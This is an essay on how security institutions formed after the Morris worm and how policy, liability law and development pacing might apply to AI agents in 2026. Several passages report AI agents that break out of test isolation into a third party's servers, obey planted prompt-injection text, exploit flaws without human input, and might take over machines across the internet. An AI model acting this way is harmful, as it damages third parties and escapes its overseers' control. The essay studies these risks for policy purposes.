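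In 1987 a federal policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the centre adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". Evaluations rose from four in 1990 to 17 in 1994. Most vendors submitted their standard operating systems, so an agency could hardly buy one without a C2 evaluation. The scheme had succeeded, but at a grade its designers had considered a starting point. The features C2 required are common today, though Lipner thinks vendors might have added them anyway.

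### Why a good grade did not mean a safe product

In the late 1990s, people who looked for flaws in commercial software showed that evaluated products did no better under attack than unevaluated ones. An evaluator could confirm that a system had passwords, logs and access controls, but an attacker needed only one programming error. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, adds that the grades were explicitly for standalone computers, whereas the worms attacked computers on a network.

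In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson explained why even thorough testing may not help much. Suppose a large product has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours can expect to find one. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds about 1 percent of the bugs, and so has a 99 percent chance of missing the one the attacker found. (Anderson gives 10 percent, apparently an arithmetic slip, but the argument still works.) The defender's odds improve if a single change, such as a better compiler, removes a whole class of bugs.

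European governments then let vendors choose and pay the commercial laboratories that evaluated their products, a change Anderson considered worse than anything in the Orange Book. The US government had evaluated products it intended to use itself. The international Common Criteria, which replaced both schemes from 1999, kept the European arrangement. Vendors therefore had a reason to look for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and found the results unsatisfactory in all of them, although disputed cases are likely to be the worst.

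In 2014 the American successor to the evaluation centre announced that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost, and it switched to narrow tests of particular security features. Lipner concludes that the Orange Book probably did more harm than good, largely because the government was too small a customer to change how vendors built their products.

### Why sellers did not pay for flaws

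Buyers of most goods can sue if a defect injures them. Software makers avoided much of this risk through their licences, which typically supplied the program "as is" and limited any refund to the purchase price. In 2000 the Supreme Court of Washington State upheld such a limit against M. A. Mortenson, a building contractor that had bid $1.95 million too low because of a bug in its bidding software. Timberline, which made the software, already knew about the bug. American product liability law was little help to such customers either, since it generally covers injuries and damaged property and leaves purely financial losses to contract law.

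These limits were defensible. A maker can't foresee every use of a $50 program, and one bug can cause losses on millions of machines at once. Volunteers who give software away would probably stop if strangers could sue them. But the limits also removed a reason to be careful. Anderson gives the example of disputed cash machine withdrawals, where the burden of proof fell on the bank in the United States and on the customer in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands. American banks spent less on security than European ones, but they spent it more effectively and had much less fraud.

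Customers couldn't tell which products were safer, which made it hard to demand better licences or pay more for safety. Anderson compared them to buyers of used cars. Suppose 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer about $2,000, the average value. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a software maker that spends more on security can't recover the cost if buyers can't see the difference.

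The comparison assumes that sellers know how secure their products are, but Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) argues that they are just as ignorant as buyers. It cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its own security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. The objection is reasonable for products whose flaws nobody has found. But Timberline knew about its bug, and Berkeley knew about the mail feature that the Morris worm used. Liability would help in either case, because it gives makers a reason to find out how secure their products are.

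Software companies had a reason to ship quickly, too. Software becomes more valuable as more people use it, so the first product to win a market often keeps it. Anderson considered it perfectly rational for a company to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Strict security would also have made it harder for outside programmers to write the applications that attracted users.

People had been discussing remedies for years. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), an influential American report, considered liability as one of the pressures that might improve products. In 2000 the economist Hal Varian proposed that network operators should pay for floods of hostile traffic that start on their networks, which would have given them a financial reason to prevent them. Neither idea became general law at the time.

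### The worms that changed Microsoft

Between 1999 and 2004, a new worm or virus disrupted large parts of the internet every few months. ILOVEYOU, Code Red, Nimda and others followed Melissa, which had tested the response teams in 1999. In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes. It did its damage by flooding networks with traffic as it looked for more machines to infect, and carried no destructive code. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited six months earlier.

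*Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) describes how an investment bank, on its security team's advice, cut itself off from the internet for a week while it patched its machines, at a cost of millions of dollars. The bank knew in principle how to defend itself, but every worm for which Healey led its response exploited Microsoft's software. Healey cites Tom Johansmeyer's estimate that the worms of those years caused more than $250 billion in losses, in 2025 dollars. Estimates for the Morris worm differed by a factor of several hundred, so this one may also be far off, but the losses were clearly large.

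Microsoft had changed course a year before Slammer. In September 2001, after Code Red and Nimda, the market researcher Gartner advised companies hit by both to look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server. In January 2002 Bill Gates told staff to put security ahead of new features. Healey, citing a book by Scott Shapiro, recounts that the company then stopped developing Windows features for two months while security engineers retrained 8,500 employees. That is roughly 1,400 person-years of work.

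The results took time to appear. Slammer could spread in 2003 because customers were still running the old software. The flaw that the Blaster worm used that summer was also in Windows Server 2003, the first version of Windows released after the halt. Large worms became less common after 2004, when Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall by default, although the Conficker worm infected millions of machines starting in 2008.

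### Why did pressure work on Microsoft?

Customers could see the damage and knew whom to blame. When the Slammer worm took a bank offline, the bank's managers knew without a laboratory test that something was wrong with the product. Banks and other large customers also bought from Microsoft repeatedly, and some had alternatives for their web servers, though far fewer for their office computers. Microsoft could improve the product for everyone, and it had enough money to pause development for two months.

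Another possible reason, based on Anderson's theory, is that Microsoft had already won the personal computer market by 2002, so a delay was much less dangerous for it than ten years earlier. If this is right, customer pressure tends to work only after insecure products are already widespread.

These conditions were unusual. Most software comes from smaller companies, and a break-in often involves products from several of them. From the mid-2000s criminals and spies also relied more on quiet intrusions, according to Healey, and a company that doesn't know about a break-in won't complain to its supplier. Makers of firewalls had large, repeat customers too, but attackers still regularly used flaws in their products 20 years later. Switching suppliers may not have helped those customers much, since rival products also had flaws.

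| Weakness | Publicly known | Workable remedy | Remedy in general use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worms can spread through flaws in Windows | By 2001 | 2002, secure development | About 2004, with later exceptions |
| Buyers can't judge how secure a product is | By 1983, when the Orange Book tried to help | Only narrow tests of features | Not yet |
| Makers don't pay for the harm their flaws cause | By 1991 | 2024, a new EU law | Not yet |

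### Europe makes software a product

The EU has had product liability rules since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, and updated them in 2024. The new directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault, and it expressly covers software and AI. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that the new directive also eases the burden of proof, which is important when the evidence is inside a company's code.

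A licence can't exclude this liability. LexBlog's *EU member states begin rolling out new product liability rules* (2025) adds that people can claim for psychological harm, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that German consumers will be able to claim for lost data. A manufacturer can be liable for a faulty or missing security update for as long as it controls the software, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. But Timberline's customer would still lose, because the directive protects people, not companies, and doesn't cover purely financial losses. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves claims based on contracts or fault to national law.

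Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many were late. Fewer than four months before the deadline, Baird (2026) counted three that had finished and twelve more with drafts. The German parliament scheduled a vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) and passed the law that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, press release, 2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

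The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to certification. It requires makers of connected devices and software to plan, design and maintain them securely, and some important products may need an outside assessment before sale. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The main requirements follow on 11 December 2027. Tsai (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, quotes a developer who calls the main requirements "extremely heavy", partly because makers must provide free security updates for at least five years. Unlike the Orange Book, the Act applies whether or not customers ask for security, but its requirements will still have to measure something that matters to attackers.

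### Government testing of AI models

In the United States, testing before sale has returned in a different form. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing.

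Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person. Anthropic concluded that it had to shut them down for everyone, and they stayed off for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Later in June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July.

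Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice. The think tank often criticises the administration, but Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a more conservative organisation, had reached the same conclusion in June. The description is convincing for the largest developers, which have seen what the government can do to a company's products, but less so for others. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that downloadable models made by American companies are exempt, although nobody can recall such a model after its release.

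The review also has a different purpose from the Orange Book. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), it concentrates on advanced hacking ability and other threats to national security. Reviewers therefore want to know how much damage a model could do in the wrong hands. A customer who connects an agent to an inbox needs to know how easily a stranger could take control of the agent, and a model could pass the review while still being easy to take over.

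Companies and customers can't check what the reviewers measure. Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026) that the government had still not published the framework, and that it was unclear which models it covered. Although the Orange Book was public, vendors and evaluators still argued about it for 15 years.

### Does a test result stay valid after an update?

An Orange Book grade applied to a particular version of a product. Some vendors repeated the evaluation for new versions, and in 1989 the centre introduced a scheme that let a vendor's own trained staff vouch for updates. This was a reasonable compromise for an operating system, because its engineers could list the lines of code they had changed.

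A model is harder to re-evaluate this way because retraining can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. A model's behaviour also depends on the product around it. OpenAI's models attacked infrastructure far less often with its public product's software and instructions than without them. A certificate for Anthropic's new model alone would have missed the successful attacks in the September coding test, which were all on the older model that stood in for it.

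Users then change the agent again by connecting tools. OpenAI's Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps, or about eight million possible pairs. An attacker might use one app to plant instructions and another to send data out, so testing each app separately isn't enough. No evaluator could test every combination, and an owner can change an app the day after it's tested.

It would be more realistic to certify the parts that don't depend on the model's judgement. A permission check that stops an agent from sending mail outside the company is ordinary software, and an evaluator can retest it after each update. Like the narrow tests that replaced the Orange Book, this would show that a feature works but not that the whole product is safe. For the model itself, repeated tests with published results are probably more useful than a single certificate. Gray Swan's comparison of companies' models,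 for example, gives buyers some of the information that Anderson's customers lacked.

### Who pays when an agent causes harm?

The new EU directive will give some victims a claim against an agent's maker. The table shows the case where an agent sold after 8 December 2026 obeys planted text and a court finds the product defective.

| What the agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
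|---|---|
| Deletes a family's photos | Probably, for lost private data |
| Reveals private messages, and the user develops a diagnosed depression | Probably, for psychological harm |
| Sends the user's savings to a stranger | Probably not, because the loss is purely financial |
| Deletes a company's customer records | No, because the data are for professional use |
| Breaks into another company's servers | No, because the victim is a company |

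The maker can't avoid liability just because an attacker planted the text. It also can't rely much on the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, since prompt injection has been publicly known since 2022. A warning may not help either, because under the directive it doesn't make a defective product safe. The maker's best argument is probably that the agent wasn't defective, because people have no right to expect complete resistance to an attack that nobody can fully prevent. Courts have yet to decide how much resistance people can expect.

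If a small firm builds an agent on another company's model, the firm counts as the manufacturer, and the model's developer may also be liable as the maker of a defective component. This helps a victim who can't tell which company was responsible, though the two companies may then dispute who should pay.

In North America, courts and investigators mostly have to apply older law. Alabama's attorney general is using consumer protection law to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Under a model law from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, automated programs can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A user whose agent agrees a price on Facebook Marketplace may therefore have to honour it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot gave them wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected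 the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was small and doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that a company can't easily blame its software.

None of these rules clearly covers harm like that suffered by Hugging Face, where a developer's agents broke into a third party's systems during a test. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October 2026, and that one of them wanted it to cover testing and development too. Centre-right members replied that the AI Act was enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can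 carry out cyberattacks on their own, but neither the EU nor the United States has adopted one.

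## Can institutions for AI agents form faster?

Response teams took 15 to 22 years to spread after 1988, and the EU did not rewrite its liability law for software until 2024. Institutions for AI agents have a head start, because response teams, disclosure rules and some laws already exist, and a few developers run most of the popular agents. But they also have less time, because attackers often exploit a new flaw within days and developers release new models every few months.

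### Learning from cheap accidents

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) applies an idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow to the break-in at Hugging Face. In 1984, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Perrow argued that even flawless management can't prevent accidents in some complex technologies, because parts interact in ways nobody planned and one failure sets off the next before the operators understand what is happening. He called these "normal accidents" and suggested that society might redesign or abandon some of the technologies that produce them.

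The essay accepts the diagnosis but not the remedy. It argues that society can decide it is better to accept accidents than to rebuild a technology from the ground up, and that accidents show people what to fix. The Morris worm was a relatively mild lesson because it began in the United States, its author meant no harm, and experts could work out what had happened. The essay recommends studying the messages that OpenAI's agents left one another as closely as experts studied the worm's code. It also warns that banning whole categories of experiment would hold back progress without preparing anyone to respond when an experiment escapes.

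What happened in July probably wasn't a "normal accident", one that even flawless management would have failed to prevent, because better isolation would probably have kept the agents in. The practical argument still holds, because people can also learn from an avoidable accident, as long as the company involved publishes enough about it.

Even this essay is not optimistic that institutions will form quickly. It points out that the network of response teams was not complete until 2005, and says that institutions for AI will not have anything close to two decades to form.

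### Will people adopt agents slowly enough?

*AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a reason to expect that institutions will have more time to form. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from getting people to adopt them. A new model can appear suddenly, but organisations still have to change how they work. Factories needed decades to benefit from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones.

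If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions have decades to adapt. The two recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from surprises instead of trying to predict them all. Their proposals include early warning systems, compulsory incident reports, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to use AI. Many of the defences already exist. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, but mail filters and browser warnings can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the email. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan concluded about society's readiness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

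Personal agents are a difficult case for this theory. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had not yet seen rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks, and listed the speed of adoption as something to watch. OpenClaw's rapid growth in early 2026 and Muse's mistake with a user's home address suggest that some people did not wait for proof that agents were reliable. The theory is more convincing for hospitals and other places where regulators or employers control what people may use.

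A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, says that institutions will have to react nimbly to effects nobody can foresee. That is a lot to ask, because most of the internet's institutions reacted slowly even to problems that engineers had described years earlier.

### Central repair and AI for defenders

The best reason to expect faster repairs is that a developer can update every copy of an agent it runs on its own servers, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak. The developer still has to produce the fix, which took Microsoft months.

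Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that concentration also has a drawback. If many products rely on the same model, an attacker who finds one weakness can use it against all of them, much as worms exploited flaws shared by Windows computers in the 2000s. A few large developers can repair agents faster than Unix vendors repaired their systems in 1988, but until they do, more people are exposed to the same flaw.

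AI may also help defenders more than attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders can search their own systems for flaws and fix them before anyone else looks. Healey is much more doubtful, and expects the gains to go mainly to a "security one percent" with money and skilled staff, and to customers whom the big AI companies protect. Old hospital equipment, industrial controls and home routers mostly lack that protection. Fixing a flaw is also harder than finding it, because engineers have to check that the patch doesn't break anything else.

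Attackers can also use flaws that defenders find. An AI research agent discovered one in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) cites a Google study which found that one group of attackers used the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups did so within seven days.

### How long do defenders have?

Healey writes that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first confirmed attack has fallen from about ten months to three hours in five years, and that organisations take 243 days on average to install a patch. His figures are the most alarming in circulation. Other measurements from 2026 suggest that attacks begin days after disclosure and that patching takes about three months.

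The security company Rapid7 found that 71 percent of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*, reports that Rapid7 found serious flaws were exploited within three days on average. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 flaws that attackers used between late 2024 and mid-2026. Attacks on 36 percent began within a day of publication, and another 27 percent within a week. Both companies sell security products, but their results agree fairly well.

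Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to be using. This is consistent with Healey's average of 243 days, since a few very slow organisations can pull an average far above the median. Some organisations never finish patching. Sultan (2026), in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*, reports Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed about a quarter of the known exploited flaws detected on their systems, and that repairs were getting slower.

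Suppose a serious flaw and its patch both become public on 1 March and attacks begin on 4 March. An organisation that takes 87 days to install the patch finishes on 27 May, after 84 days of exposure. If it patches twice as fast, it is still exposed for about 40 days. A developer that updates its own servers on 3 March is never exposed to those attacks. So modest improvements in patching speed don't help much, while central repair could prevent the exposure entirely.

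Google found that attackers had used only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Defenders could keep up if they knew which flaws to fix first, but often the best evidence is that an attack has already begun. Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate has risen by about two-thirds. Its researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and turn them into working attacks. Healey cites an Anthropic test in which Mythos did this within hours, producing eight complete exploits from known flaws for less than $20,000. But Rapid7 saw AI in only 8 percent of the incidents it tracked, so AI can't yet be blamed for most of the patching problem.

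These figures are for ordinary software, but agents depend on it. Google counted more than 1,500 flaws disclosed in AI-related programs in 2026, half of them in frameworks that connect models to tools. Prompt injection has no patching time to measure, because no complete patch exists.

### What does the internet's survival prove?

The internet survived its early insecurity and became enormously useful. People who favour adaptation can cite this, but there was only one internet, and a single success is weak evidence that the method was sound.

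Suppose a sound approach to security would avoid disaster 95 percent of the time and a reckless one 50 percent of the time. Someone who thinks the two approaches equally likely and then learns that no disaster happened should raise the chance that the approach was sound from 50 percent to only about 66 percent. The numbers are invented, but avoiding disaster is weak evidence of a sound approach whenever a reckless one has a good chance of avoiding it too. There is also direct evidence of luck, since a slightly better version of the Morris worm could have erased files.

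Judging the internet by its survival also leaves out what its insecurity cost companies and users. Worms caused enormous losses between 1999 and 2004, even though the network as a whole kept working. About a quarter of tested networks still let out packets with forged addresses.

Harm from agents may also be complete before a warning reaches others. The July break-in had been over for a week before the two companies connected their investigations. Standards take even longer to write. RFC 2350, the standard for response teams, took almost four years, whereas Anthropic released Fable 5.1 within about three months of Fable 5. So a standard for agents will have to describe something more stable than one model's behaviour.

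In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a more extreme version of this worry. He feared in September that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over machines across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast by someone who sells the technology, and nothing on that scale has happened. But an accident that large would not be a cheap one to learn from.

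### Should development slow down?

If institutions can't speed up enough, the alternative is to slow the technology. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) noted that the number soon reached 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate one. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that OpenAI supported the effort and argues that companies and governments will be unable to coordinate later if nobody lays the groundwork now.

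Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that companies may have to pace development to give society time "to harden" around new capabilities.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would assess the risks of each advanced model, submit it to compulsory outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block a release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Companies would have to wait before using a new, much stronger model to help build its successors, and the law would also limit how quickly capabilities advance across the industry.

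Anthropic has taken two small steps on its own. When a new model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later models. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

The waiting period would probably delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by only a few months. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for the industry. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep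 working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Forecasts like this depend heavily on their assumptions, but the result is far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September.

Four months is longer than the US government took to announce its first response centre after the Morris worm, but far too short to spread such centres around the world. The waiting period also applies to companies' own research. People could keep connecting their inboxes to agents already on sale, and those agents would still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

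Some critics therefore want much more than Amodei proposes. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and seek an international agreement, because he thinks safety work will take many years. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the plan to slowing a car slightly in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

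### Who gains from a slowdown?

Others suspect that the proposals protect the companies making them. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic can't afford to lose its place in an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast. The complaint also comes from the left. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says the November plan got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

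David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked in September why companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). They don't, as Anthropic's delay shows, but a company that slows down alone falls behind, and the public still faces the risk from its rivals' models. Source filtering has the same problem. Amodei adds that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

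The suspicion is more reasonable for some parts of the plan than for others. An industry-wide limit on progress could preserve the current ranking of companies, and rich companies can more easily afford compulsory testing. But a wait that applies only to models that advance the frontier falls hardest on whichever company is ahead. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and says that complying with regulation should not shield a company from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for either. Still, the conflict of interest is a good reason for someone else to write the details.

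### Where the comparison with 1988 breaks down

The Morris worm is the usual precedent for an accident with agents, but the two situations differ in ways that push in opposite directions.

| Difference | Early internet | AI agents in 2026 | Does it favour faster adaptation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions at the start | No organised incident response | Response teams, disclosure rules and some laws | Yes |
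| Repair | Each site installs its own patches | A developer can update the agents it hosts | Yes, though many users share each flaw |
| Withdrawal | Each site disconnects itself | A developer can switch off a hosted model | Yes, unless people have downloaded it |
| Evidence | Experts had to reconstruct the worm's code | Agents leave messages and written reasoning | Yes, if the company shares them |
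| Behaviour | A fixed program | A model that chooses its next step | No |
| Money within reach | Very little | Bank accounts, shops and company systems | Mostly no |

The most serious difference is in behaviour. Once experts had turned the worm back into readable code, they knew everything it could do. An agent can look for another route when one is closed, and the record of one attack doesn't show what it will try next time. In November, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that Google and its security firm Mandiant had found an AI framework exploiting flaws without human input. But those flaws already had patches, and installing them would have protected the targets against that part of the attack.

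Healey recalls that early intruders were mostly amateurs looking for amusement or prestige, because a break-in offered no easy way to make money. There were exceptions, such as Vladimir Levin, who stole $10 million from Citibank in 1994, but the first response teams had years to practise before professional criminals arrived in large numbers. Institutions for AI agents won't have those years, as the theft from Binance showed. However, the users and makers of agents can afford better protection than a centre with four part-time staff, if they choose to pay for it.

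Being able to withdraw models centrally is an advantage, and OpenAI used it after the July incident. But it also means that defenders depend on access that can be cut off. When a government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, defenders lost access too. Healey takes this as a warning that politics could interrupt the protection other organisations rely on.

Once anyone can download a model, however, nobody can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous or take it away from a defender. Hugging Face's investigators needed such a model in July. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour open models for this kind of resilience, but concede that such models would make a superintelligent system harder to control.
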